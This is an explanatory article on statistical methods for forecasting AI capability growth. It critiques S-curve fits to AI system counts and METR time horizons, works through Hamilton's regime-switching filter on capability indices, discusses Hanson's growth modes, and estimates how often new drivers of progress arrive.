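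Even with perfect data, the date of the handoff depends on whether it is defined by share of gains or by share of total capability. Take two neighbouring drivers from the regular chain, with the second's ceiling four times as high, midpoints two years apart and widths of half a year. The second driver overtakes the first in yearly gains about 6 months after the first one's midpoint, and in total contribution about 17 months after that midpoint. Forecasters therefore need to choose one definition before comparing handoffs.

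### Limits of the analogy

Substitution models take the successor's arrival as given. In Norton and Bass's model, the successor's release date τ₂ is an input, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic state that their model "does not predict the introduction of a new technology". To include solar power or fusion, they assumed that one of them would enter in 2000 and grow as fast as nuclear power.

This mattered little for world energy, where a source with 1% of the market needed another century to reach half, so forecasters could make a reasonable forecast for the next few decades without foreseeing the next source. In a 1.5-year takeover, however, a driver goes from 1% to 50% in 19 months. A substitution model of AI could therefore miss the most important driver of the year after next because it did not yet appear in the data.

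Early gains do not guarantee a takeover either. Fisher and Pry assumed that once a new technology had won a few per cent of the market, it would go on to replace the old one completely. Oyarzun and Ruf point out that when adoption is partly random, people may abandon a new technology altogether by chance, even if adoption tends to rise on average. A forecaster who applies Fisher and Pry's equation to every promising method in AI will predict too many handoffs, because the historical cases behind it are mainly technologies that succeeded.

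The analogy is weakest where drivers depend on each other. Detergent can replace soap entirely because it works without it, but reasoning training needs a strong pretrained model. In *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change*, Robinson objects more generally that simple competitive models mislead because technologies also complement one another and evolve together, which is probably as important as competition.

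Whether drivers are substitutes or complements can reverse a forecast for AI. In a substitution model, pretraining regains share from reasoning training if it improves. But if the two drivers multiply each other's effects, developers may respond to better pretraining by spending more on both.

Substitution models suit the spread of a known method among developers better than they suit total capability, because a developer's next model either uses the method or doesn't. For total capability, a forecaster can take from them at most a range for the width of the next S-curve. That range should be broad, because the slowest takeover in Fisher and Pry's list lasted seven times as long as the fastest.

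## Fitting several S-curves to AI data

Two research teams have fitted combinations of S-curves to AI data, and both concluded that the current wave of progress was at or near its fastest point. Jin and colleagues counted AI systems from 1950 to 2023, while Ge and colleagues used METR's time horizons up to November 2025. Both datasets end well before the newest S-curve levels off.

### Three waves of AI systems

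Jin and colleagues took their data from Our World in Data, which keeps a running total of well-known AI systems. They fitted

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)),

where a₀ is a starting level and each wave i has its own ceiling aᵢ, midpoint mᵢ and width wᵢ. They chose three waves in advance, because historians usually describe AI as three booms separated by two slumps. A least-squares procedure then found the other values.

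| Wave | Ceiling (systems) | Midpoint | Width (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1957.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 63 | 1993.25 | 7.32 |
| 3 | 1,665 | 2024.46 | 4.33 |

Growth in the third wave therefore peaks in June 2024, at 96 systems a year. The rate falls to 28 a year in 2035 and 10 in 2040. Jin and colleagues treat a wave as over once it is two standard deviations past its midpoint, with one standard deviation equal to πw/√3. For the third wave this gives 2040, when the curve has reached 97% of its ceiling. A similar fit to the number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv has its midpoint in late 2024 and ends in 2036. From these results, Jin and colleagues forecast that the wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough comes first, and they expect such a breakthrough.

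They compared the three-wave formula with four others using the AIC, which is similar to the BIC but penalizes extra parameters less. A lower AIC is better.

| Formula | AIC | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Three logistic waves | 168.55 | 99.96% |
| Log-periodic power law | 168.88 | 99.95% |
| One logistic curve | 371.08 | 98.5% |
| Exponential | 443.68 | 94.5% |
| Polynomial | 467.94 | 92.3% |

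The exponential fits poorly because it applies a single growth rate to more than seventy years, including two slumps. That is good evidence against a constant rate since 1950, but it is barely relevant to whether the current wave will level off.

The log-periodic power law, which researchers have mostly used to study financial bubbles, is a more serious alternative. In its usual form, growth accelerates towards a critical date, with increasingly rapid oscillations. The AIC difference of 0.33 favours the three waves over this formula by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. The BIC would probably favour the log-periodic formula, because it normally has seven parameters and three waves need nine or ten. Jin and colleagues conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future, but a formula that normally contains a singularity fits their data about equally well.

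### Problems with a running total

A count of systems does not measure capability, since an early neural network and GPT-4 each add one to the total. If only three companies could afford to build leading models, the count would grow slowly however good those models were. Counts for the last few years may also be too low, if the people who compile the list need time to recognise a system as notable. And because the total is cumulative, reaching a ceiling would mean that nobody ever produces another notable system, which is a much stranger forecast than a slowdown in progress.

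Almost any smooth curve also appears to fit cumulative data well. Suppose a field produces a random number of systems, between 50 and 150, each year for 20 years. A straight line through the running total would typically explain more than 99% of its variation, even though the yearly numbers have no pattern. Even the worst formula in the comparison above explains 92%.

The errors also carry over. If one year produces 30 more systems than the curve predicts, every later total starts out 30 too high. The AIC assumes independent errors, so it exaggerates the differences between formulas. Fitting the number of new systems per year would have been a fairer test.

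Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves for academia, industry and collaborations between the two, which provide a check on the ceiling. The totals below leave out the small starting level a₀.

| Year | Curve for all systems | Sum of the three separate curves |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 771 | 768 |
| 2040 | 1,699 | 1,247 |

The two methods give nearly identical totals for the last year of data, but their forecasts for 2040 differ by 452 systems. Each of the separate curves had passed its last midpoint by 2023, so growth in their sum was already slowing, while growth in the curve for all systems was still accelerating.

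The study's 95% confidence band understates this uncertainty. Its formula is meant for a straight line, and it accounts for scatter around the curve but not for uncertainty about the ceiling. With the error variance that Jin and colleagues report, the band in 2040 extends at most about three systems above and below the forecast.

### Ceilings that differ tenfold

The same difficulty affects any S-curve fitted to data from before its midpoint. Suppose that the time horizon of the best AI models follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10 hours, a width of one year and a midpoint in year 6. A forecaster has data only for years 1 to 5 and assumes a ceiling of 100 hours. The best fit to the logarithms of the data then has a width of 1.07 years and a midpoint at year 8.8.

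| Year | True curve, ceiling 10 hours | Fitted curve, ceiling 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 2 | 10.8 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| 3 | 28 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 4 | 72 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 5 | 2.7 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 6 | 5.0 hours | 7.0 hours |
| 8 | 8.8 hours | 33 hours |
| 10 | 9.8 hours | 76 hours |

The curves stay within about 6% of each other during the five observed years but differ almost eightfold by year 10. A curve with the wrong ceiling still fits the observed years closely because small changes in its width and midpoint make up for the error.

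If each measurement has an error of about 20%, the five measurements would typically favour the true ceiling by odds of only 1.13 to 1. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take about 90 measurements from the same five years. Time horizon measurements are less precise than this, and far fewer than 90 models have set a record.

METR says it does not fit a logistic curve to its own data partly because small differences in data from the left side of the curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. METR adds that it has seen no sign that growth in the time horizon is slowing.

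### S-curves through METR's time horizons

Ge and colleagues challenged METR's forecast with METR's own measurements. Of the 28 models in the data, they used the 15 that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had fitted an exponential that doubled about every seven months, and had reported that a logistic curve would put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted

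horizon = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂),

where γ is the ceiling and δ₁ and δ₂ set the width and midpoint. Their inflection point was 6 June 2025, more than five months before the last model in the data.

That date implies a low ceiling, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the fitted curve typically differs from a model's horizon by only about five minutes. The curve's ceiling therefore cannot be much above four and a half hours.

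They also fitted their two-driver model, base × (1 + γ × reasoning), using a logistic function of release date for each driver. The base curve's inflection point was 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve's was 6 June 2026. According to this fit, pretraining began to slow about ten weeks after the first reasoning model arrived, and reasoning would start to slow in mid-2026. The model's theoretical basis is their theorem about products of logistic curves.

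The data are barely enough to separate the effects of the two drivers. The last model in the set that certainly had no reasoning training is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month before the estimated inflection point of the base curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended reasoning. The other later models are all reasoning models, for which METR could measure only the combined result, so the estimate of how much came from the base depends mainly on the assumed formula. The reasoning curve is also hard to estimate, because its estimated inflection point is more than six months after the last observation.

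The estimates are also hard to reconcile with the paper's history of AI. Ge and colleagues write that base capabilities improved exponentially until 2023 and then plateaued because scaling had become too expensive. But their estimates put the base curve's inflection point in November 2024, when it would have been growing fastest in hours per year.

### Errors in hours and errors in logarithms

Ge and colleagues compared the fits by mean squared error, the average squared gap between each model's measured horizon and the curve. They give no unit, but the values make sense only in squared minutes. The last column shows the square root, a typical error in minutes.

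| Fit | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two drivers, both logistic | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two drivers, both flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two drivers, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The comparison favors the logistic curve, which appears to fit much better than METR's exponential, because it is the only curve in the table fitted by minimizing this particular error. METR minimized squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the two-driver fits maximized the probability of the AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks.

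In the last row, the model with two exponential drivers has an error more than eight times as large as METR's, even though it can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly by making the effect of reasoning very small. If both fits had minimized the same error, the two-driver model would have done at least about as well. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the fitting methods differ. They also point out that their model has more parameters than METR's and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

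Measuring errors in minutes or hours also gives the latest models most of the influence on the fit. Suppose a curve puts a two-second horizon at 20 seconds, ten times too high. The error is 0.3 minutes, or 0.09 when squared. If the curve is only 10% too high for a 160-minute horizon, the error is 16 minutes, or 256 when squared. The second error counts almost 3,000 times as much as the first. If the errors are measured in logarithms instead, the tenfold error counts almost 600 times as much as the 10% error.

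The 15 release dates are enough to estimate how the influence is distributed. If horizons double every seven months, the squared error from a given percentage miss quadruples over the same period.

| Models | Share of influence, errors in hours | Share of influence, errors in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, 2019 to 2023 | 0.4% | 33% |
| Six models, May 2024 to February 2025 | 18% | 40% |
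| Four models, April to November 2025 | 82% | 27% |

A curve fitted to horizons in hours therefore depends mostly on o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Ge and colleagues describe recent progress as a steep straight line in hours, after a long period in which horizons were close to zero. A logistic curve is almost straight around its inflection point, so the fit places that point among these last few models. The earlier years of steady doubling provide little evidence against this fit, because horizons were so short that almost any curve close to zero matches them.

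A forecaster may have reason to give recent models more weight, since progress in the older ones had a different driver and they may be little help in predicting the next year. But the forecaster can do that explicitly by starting the data at a later date. It is better to fit the logarithms of the remaining models' time horizons, because measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon.

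### What later models showed

METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper by Ge and colleagues. The estimated horizon was about five hours, already above the logistic curve's approximate ceiling, though with a wide margin of error. The paper's data ended just before that model.

On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Its corrected estimate was about 12 hours. This exceeds the ceiling by less than it seems, because METR (2026) had enlarged its task suite in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. A ceiling of four and a half hours on the old suite corresponds to about seven on the new one, which is within the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours).

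Results on individual tasks are more direct evidence against the low ceiling. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Even so, this result would be surprising if the best models were close to a permanent limit of seven hours.

By November 2026 the curve no longer fit the data, even with a reasonable allowance for error. GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the update by Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A shorter doubling time counts against any single logistic curve, whatever its ceiling, because its percentage growth always falls.

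The two-driver model's forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month exponential for longer, until about 3 July 2026, and then dropped below it as predicted progress levelled off. The actual time horizon was growing almost twice as fast as that exponential, and both the model and the exponential were too low well before July. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 gives a little under seven hours by 3 July, or about ten hours on the enlarged suite. Opus 4.6 already had a higher central estimate in February.

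Cotra's forecast from January 2026 was also too low. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The exponential came closer than the single S-curve, but extrapolating its seven-month doubling time still gave a forecast that was far too low.

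### The dispute over the paper

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, ranks the paper by Ge and colleagues first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified S-curves. Second place goes to repeated official forecasts that solar power growth was about to level off, and third to United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilise. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but argues that it need not end when someone happens to analyse it. For a trend that nobody understands, he defaults to Lindy's law and expects it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

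The criticism of the single S-curve is fair, and the solar forecasts show that people can repeat the mistake for years. But a list of only failed forecasts doesn't show how often forecasts of a slowdown are right. For example, a 1976 forecast that the airspeed record was about to level off would have been correct.

Ge and colleagues also said they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to produce a rigorous forecast. They called continued exponential growth plausible, but elsewhere in the paper they made the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods. That claim is more prominent in the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference. The original title asked whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially, and *Position* states in its title that they are not, though its abstract keeps the same modest aim.

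The paper was largely right about fragility, although the seven-month forecast failed because progress was faster than it predicted. Single S-curve fits are fragile too. METR and Ge and colleagues both fitted logistic curves to time horizons, but one put the inflection point far in the future and the other put it in the past. A reader who took only the paper's warning would have widened the range of forecasts in both directions, but treating the plateau as the most likely outcome would have produced a worse forecast than the exponential.

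The failure of the two-driver forecast is harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if there was no further breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and left it to experts to judge whether one would come. The fitted ceiling may have been wrong because developers had more room to improve reasoning training than the curve implied. Or the condition may not have held because a new driver had arrived, such as AI's own help with research. Forecasters cannot distinguish these explanations from time horizons alone, since a higher ceiling and an extra S-curve can produce the same rise. A forecaster who adds another curve after every miss will always fit the past, so a useful test must fix in advance a rule for when new drivers arrive and how large they are.

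## Regime-switching models

In a regime-switching model, progress has a few possible growth rates and, in each period, some probability of switching from one to another. The model uses the same probabilities to explain past changes in growth rate and to forecast future ones. Segmented regression also divides a record into regimes, but it treats each break as a one-off and gives no probability for the next.

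Economists developed regime-switching models to study recessions. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, proposed that an economy's growth rate depends on a state that nobody observes directly. He applied the method to American output after the Second World War and found one state with positive growth and one with negative growth, which matched the business cycle. A typical recession left output permanently 3% lower. In a stacked S-curve model, a delay in the arrival of the next driver of progress also leaves the level permanently lower.

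### An unobserved state

Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, gives the simplest version of the model:

gain in period t = m(state in period t) + error.

Each state has its own mean gain m, and the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The state follows a Markov chain, so the probability of each state next period depends only on the current state. A two-state model has five parameters: two means, σ and two switching probabilities.

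The official dates of American recessions imply that output grows by 4.5% a year in expansions, and that an expansion has a 95% chance of continuing for another quarter. Hamilton got very similar results when he ignored the dates and estimated the model from output alone. The United States has had about a dozen recessions since the war, so the data contain many switches in each direction.

### The Hamilton filter

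The forecaster has to infer the current state from the gains. The Hamilton filter does this by repeating three steps for each new observation.

1. Predict. Use the switching probabilities to turn the last estimate of the state into a forecast of the state this period.
2. Weigh. Multiply each state's predicted chance by the likelihood of the new gain in that state, which is proportional to exp(−(gain − m)²/(2σ²)).
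3. Normalise. Divide by the sum of the results, so that the chances add up to 1.

Suppose a forecaster reads a capability index twice a year. The mean gain between readings is 3 points in the slow state and 7 in the fast state, or 6 and 14 points a year, which are Epoch AI's slopes for models without and with reasoning. The standard deviation of the gain is 2.5 points, and the probability of switching states each half-year is 0.1. The forecaster starts with a 0.2 probability that the first reading will come from the fast state.

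The first gain is 6 points:

fast: 0.2 × exp(−1²/12.5) = 0.2 × 0.923 = 0.185

slow: 0.8 × exp(−3²/12.5) = 0.8 × 0.487 = 0.389

chance of the fast state = 0.185/(0.185 + 0.389) = 0.32.

For the second reading, the predicted chance of the fast state is 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.36. The second gain is 7 points, which equals the fast state's mean, so that state's weight stays at 0.36. The slow state's weight falls to 0.64 × 0.278 = 0.18. The chance of the fast state therefore rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18) = 0.67.

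The forecaster therefore needs two readings (a year of data) before the fast state becomes more likely than not. The starting value matters little. After a long run of gains of exactly 3, the chance of the fast state settles at about 4%. A gain of 7 then raises it to 35%, and a second gain of 7 raises it to 69%.

With these settings, the second and third steps together multiply the odds of the fast state by exp(0.64 × (gain − 5)). A gain of 5 is halfway between the two means and leaves the odds unchanged. A gain of 6 multiplies them by 1.9, a gain of 7 by 3.6 and a gain of 9 by 13. If the standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 2.5, a gain of 6 would multiply the odds by 13, and a single reading would be enough to indicate the fast state.

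Economists also use later readings to improve estimates for earlier periods, which they call smoothing. After the first gain, the chance that the index was already in the fast state is 0.32. After the second gain, the chance for that same half-year rises to 0.56. Hamilton's published recession probabilities are smoothed with one extra quarter of data.

The filter also helps to estimate the parameters. The sum in the third step, 0.574 for the first reading, measures how well the model predicted the gain. The forecaster scales each period's sum for the standard deviation, multiplies the scaled sums together, and chooses the parameters that make the product largest.

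### A trial on Epoch AI's scores

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough test with the same settings. The best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Treating this rise as two half-yearly gains lowers the chance of the fast state from 20% to below 1%. By 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the score had risen 10.1 points in a little over six months. This gain raises the chance to 75%. From o1-mini to GPT-5, the average gain was about 7.4 points per half-year, and the first half-yearly gain of that size raises the chance to 91%.

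Recognition is faster here than in the worked example, but part of the September gain may have been a one-time jump. The model has no state for a jump, so any large gain counts as evidence of a faster rate. If the next gain had been only 3 points, the chance of a faster rate would have fallen from 75% to 40%, and the forecaster would have needed another reading to dismiss the alarm with any confidence.

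The filter also assumes that errors in successive gains are independent. Each gain on an index is the difference between two scores, so a model that the index overrates raises one gain and lowers the next by the same amount. This makes the filter too cautious when two high gains come in a row. If luck had produced the gain of 6 in the worked example, the next gain should have been low, but it was 7.

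### Why the standard model suits AI badly

Hamilton's two-state model expects old states to return. With a 0.1 chance of switching in each direction, the index spends half its time in each state in the long run, and the average gain is 5 points per half-year. For a forecaster who is certain that the fast state holds now, the expected gain k half-years ahead is

5 + 2 × 0.8ᵏ.

The expected gain is 6.6 points in the next half-year and 5.2 points in the tenth. The expected total over five years is 57 points, compared with 70 if the fast state lasted throughout. By the earlier conversion between the index and time horizons, this 13-point gap corresponds to roughly an eightfold difference in time horizon.

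Reversion makes sense for an economy, because recessions end. If the fast state stands for reasoning training, a return to the slow state would mean that developers had abandoned a method that works, or that it had stopped producing gains and nothing had replaced it. The two-state model also cannot represent a faster third regime. One of Anthropic's estimates put its recent growth at 28.8 points a year, or 14.4 per half-year. After such a gain, the filter would give the fast state a probability close to 1, and the forecast for the next half-year would be 6.6 points. *Markov Switching* (Song and Woźniak, 2020) describes the same failure in finance, where models built on earlier bull and bear markets could not represent the crisis of 2007 and 2008, which had a different source from any downturn in their data.

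Recurring states are more plausible if they represent phases of an S-curve instead of particular drivers. Burg and Ausubel's chip record, for example, alternates between climbs and plateaus, so a model with a "climb" state and a "pause" state would describe it well, even though every climb had a different technical cause. On this reading, the year after GPT-4 was a pause, and a forecaster should expect more pauses.

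But the chip record also counts against a constant chance of switching. Koop and Potter (2004) point out in *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-Point Models* that a constant chance makes a regime more likely to end in its first period than in any later one. With a 0.1 chance per half-year, the average regime lasts five years, yet the most likely length is six months. The gaps between chip waves were much more regular, ranging from 6 to 11 years and averaging 8.4. If waves arrived at random with that average gap, the chance of all five gaps falling in that range would be about 1 in 2,000. This figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the range comes from the data and Burg and Ausubel's method would probably have merged two waves that came close together.

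A forecaster can let the switching probability depend on how long the regime has lasted, or on something observable such as research effort, instead of keeping it fixed. Song and Woźniak report that in many datasets this barely changes the estimated states. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (1998), in *Technological Developments and Factor Substitution in a Complex and Dynamic System*, object to fixed probabilities because a technology that gains an early advantage attracts further investment and becomes harder to displace, so the chance of a switch depends on the path that led to the present state.

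The shortage of switches is harder to fix. Five years of half-yearly gains include only nine points where the regime could switch, and AI progress may have switched only once in that time. If a forecaster starts by treating every switching probability as equally likely, these data give a 95% range of 2.5% to 45% per half-year, so the average regime could last anywhere from 13 months to 20 years.

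Even the number of states is hard to test. If there is only one state, the switching probabilities have no true values for the estimates to approach. Hamilton explains that the usual comparison of fits then fails, and that the BIC relies on the same conditions as that comparison. Specialised tests exist, but the one Hamilton describes in most detail requires simulating many histories without a switch.

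### States that never recur

Siddhartha Chib's *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (1998) proposes a model in which progress moves through its regimes in order and never returns to an earlier one. For example, a model with three regimes might have a 0.1 chance per period of leaving each of the first two and no chance of leaving the third.

| | To regime 1 | To regime 2 | To regime 3 |
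|---|---|---|---|
| From regime 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| From regime 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| From regime 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The filter works as before, with these probabilities in the prediction step. In the worked example, forbidding a return to the slow state raises the probability of the fast state after two readings only from 0.67 to 0.70, so whether states can recur hardly affects how well the filter recognizes the fast state. It heavily affects the forecast, because if the fast state is certain and permanent, the model predicts the full 70 points over five years.

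That prediction comes from the 1 in the bottom corner of the table. Chib's model divides the past into a fixed number of regimes, and the 1 means that the last regime never ends. For AI, this would mean that no new driver ever changes the slope again. Hamilton notes that it is unclear how to forecast with the model in this form.

Fixing the number of breaks also distorts estimates of when they happened. Suppose a forecaster has ten half-yearly gains and assumes exactly two breaks. A seemingly neutral procedure gives every possible date the same chance of being the first break, and then every later date the same chance of being the second. Koop and Potter show that this concentrates probability near the end of the record. In this example, it gives a 34% chance that the second break came just before the last gain, before the forecaster has looked at any data. Treating all 36 pairs of dates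 as equally likely would give 22%. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI progress has just sped up again could easily mistake this assumption for evidence that it has.

Koop and Potter solve this by letting some of the breaks fall after the end of the data. They then estimate the number of breaks so far, and their model allows for more later.

Assuming that states can never return may also be too strict. Song and Woźniak describe infinite hidden Markov models, in which progress can either return to an old state or enter a new one. This would suit AI in principle, since both a pause and an unprecedented acceleration are possible. But with only about ten gains to classify, the result would depend mostly on how readily the forecaster let the model create new states.

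### The slope of the next regime

A forecast also needs a growth rate for a regime that has not begun. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) extends Chib's model by assuming that every regime draws its parameters from a common distribution. Past regimes provide an estimate of that distribution, and each new regime updates it. The more past slopes varied, the wider the predicted range for the next one. The forecast averages over the possibilities of no break, one break or several, weighted by their probabilities. The method forecast US Treasury bill rates better than alternatives that ignored breaks, especially over long horizons.

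A simplified calculation shows how much two AI regimes can contribute. Let the logarithms of the slopes follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. The next logarithm then has an 80% chance of falling within

average ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of past regimes and s is their standard deviation. The multiplier t allows for the small sample and is 3.08 for two regimes, 1.89 for three and 1.64 for four.

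With Epoch AI's slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, the central forecast is 9 points a year and the range is 1 to 88. Four regimes with the same spread would narrow the range to between 3 and 27. A forecaster can get a tighter range from two regimes only by adding outside beliefs about which slopes are plausible, which Pesaran and colleagues' method requires anyway.

The central forecast of 9 is lower than the present slope of 14 because a common distribution pulls the next regime towards the average of the past. In the variant of Chib's model that Hamilton describes, the new parameters are instead scattered around the current ones, so the best guess for the next slope is 14. If the last speed-up, a factor of 2.33, were to repeat, the next slope would be 33.

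The last column below gives the expected gain over five years when starting in the fast regime, with a 0.1 chance of switching each half-year. The first row allows repeated switches between the two old states, and the other rows allow at most one switch.

| Assumption about the next regime | Slope (points a year) | Five-year gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the slow state | 6 | 57 |
| Draw from the distribution of past slopes | 9 | 60 |
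| Scatter around the current slope | 14 | 70 |
| Repeat the last speed-up | 33 | 109 |

All four rows use the same history and the same chance of a switch. The third row has the same central forecast as a single exponential in time horizon, which is a straight line on the index, so the switching model only widens the range there. The other three rows depart from the straight line almost entirely because of an assumption that cannot be tested with only one past switch.

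### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson tried to learn the pattern of regime changes from the longest record available. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models world output since two million BC using 54 data points, most of them derived from population estimates. Hanson's preferred version fits the whole record with three exponential modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance |
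|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Hanson combined the modes x and y with the formula

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a),

where a sets the sharpness of the handoff. An a of 1 gives the plain sum, a larger value makes the switch more abrupt, and a value near 0 stretches it over a long time. The estimate for the start of farming was 2.4, which fits two ways of life that competed for the same land and labour. For industry it was 0.094. Hanson suggested that industry and farming had helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

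The world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson also compared hunting with the earlier growth of the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size every 34 million years, and found that the hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast. If the next mode repeats one of these three factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

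The apparent consistency of the three factors depends on how many modes the forecaster counts. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for the preferred version, with the same number of free parameters. In this fit, the last two speed-ups are only 15-fold and 4-fold, and repeating one of the past factors gives a next doubling time between 0.05 and 4 years.

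The contrast is larger with the small-sample formula. It gives an 80% range of about 1 to 4 weeks for the next doubling time when applied to the logarithms of the three preferred factors. The range is four days to 15 years when the formula is applied to the four factors from the plain sum, and 15 years would mean no speed-up. The precision of the forecast therefore depends heavily on which description is used, even though both fit the past almost equally well.

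Hanson's dates are even less certain. If industry were replaced after producing as much growth as hunting or farming did, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson published the estimate. The comparison with brain growth gives 2072, and counting the growth in each mode differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

To test both models, Hanson refitted them to the data up to 1900. The preferred version estimated a doubling time of 6.4 years for the industrial mode, almost the same as with the full data, but moved the date of its dominance from 2020 to 2060. It therefore predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, when actual growth was 37-fold. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth, although it fits the full record slightly less well. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

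The predicted growth rate has not held up well either. The preferred version has the world economy speeding up towards a 6.3-year doubling time around 2020, but growth has been stable in recent decades. Roodman (2020) modelled world output as one continuously accelerating process with random shocks, and that model did not predict the stability either. It also did not predict the surge of the nineteenth century, which a sequence of separate modes accommodates easily, though neither description is clearly better overall.

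The data are also weak. In Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the evidence on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but treats Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess.

AI forecasters also have to decide how many modes there have been, but from a much shorter record. If Anthropic's acceleration since late 2025 marks a new regime for the whole field, the fast regime that began in 2024 lasted less than two years, and another switch could come soon. If the acceleration was just Anthropic catching up on reasoning training, the 2024 regime has not ended, and nobody has observed how long such a regime lasts.

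## Estimating how often new drivers arrive

AI progress has had so few drivers that any estimate of how often new ones arrive depends heavily on which ones the forecaster counts and the start date they choose.

### A rate from two arrivals

If new drivers arrive at a constant rate of λ (lambda) a year, the chance that none arrives in t years is exp(−λt). If two drivers arrived in the last seven years, the obvious estimate of λ is 2/7, or 0.29 a year. The chance that none arrives in the next three years is then exp(−0.86), or 42%. However, two arrivals in seven years would be unremarkable even if the true rate were half or twice that estimate. It is safer to average the forecast over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the record better.

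Statisticians often do this with a gamma distribution, which keeps the algebra simple. For S arrivals in T years, the likelihood of a given λ is proportional to λ^S · exp(−λT). The forecaster multiplies this by a prior, which expresses beliefs held before seeing the record. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone with no opinion about the rate, is proportional to λ^(−1/2). The product is

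λ^(S − 1/2) · exp(−λT),

which has the shape of a gamma distribution. Averaging exp(−λt) over that distribution gives

chance of no arrival in the next t years = (T/(T + t))^(S + 1/2).

With two arrivals in seven years, the chance of none in the next three years is (7/10)^2.5 = 41%, almost the same as before. The distribution also shows how uncertain the rate is after only two arrivals. Its central 90% runs from 0.08 to 0.79 arrivals a year, which corresponds to an average wait of 15 months to 12 years.

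Other priors give somewhat different answers. Laplace's rule of succession, the best-known formula for this kind of problem, divides the record into separate trials, and the result depends on how long each trial is. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region with no earthquakes for ten years. The chance of another quiet decade is 67% if each trial is a decade but 52% if each trial is a year. The paper replaces the rule with a continuous-time version that has the same form as the formula above, with an exponent of S + 1. If the forecaster started the record at the first arrival, the exponent is S, because an arrival that sets the starting date is no evidence about the rate. For two arrivals in seven years, these exponents give 34% and 49%, on either side of the Jeffreys figure.

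### What counts as a driver

The estimate depends more on how many arrivals are counted than on the choice of prior. The Jeffreys formula gives a 59% chance of no arrivals in the next three years if one was counted in the past seven, and a 20% chance if four were.

All of these counts are defensible. Someone who starts the record in 2019 because developers began scaling up pretraining then should count only reasoning models, which makes one. Scott Alexander's second essay on the subject, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists six landmarks on the way to modern language models:

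- neural networks (1950s)
- networks with several layers (1967)
- modern deep learning (2010)
- the Transformer (2017)
- training on human feedback, which produced chatbots (2022)
- reasoning (2024)

Two of these fall after 2019. Adding synthetic training data and AI's help with research would make four.

A longer list usually contains smaller drivers, so a gap between arrivals matters less. In the regular chain of S-curves, the growth rate equals the arrival rate times ln r, where r is the factor by which each driver multiplies capability. Four drivers that each double capability produce the same growth as two that each quadruple it over the same period. A forecaster who takes the arrival rate from the list of four and the size from the list of two would forecast twice the right growth rate.

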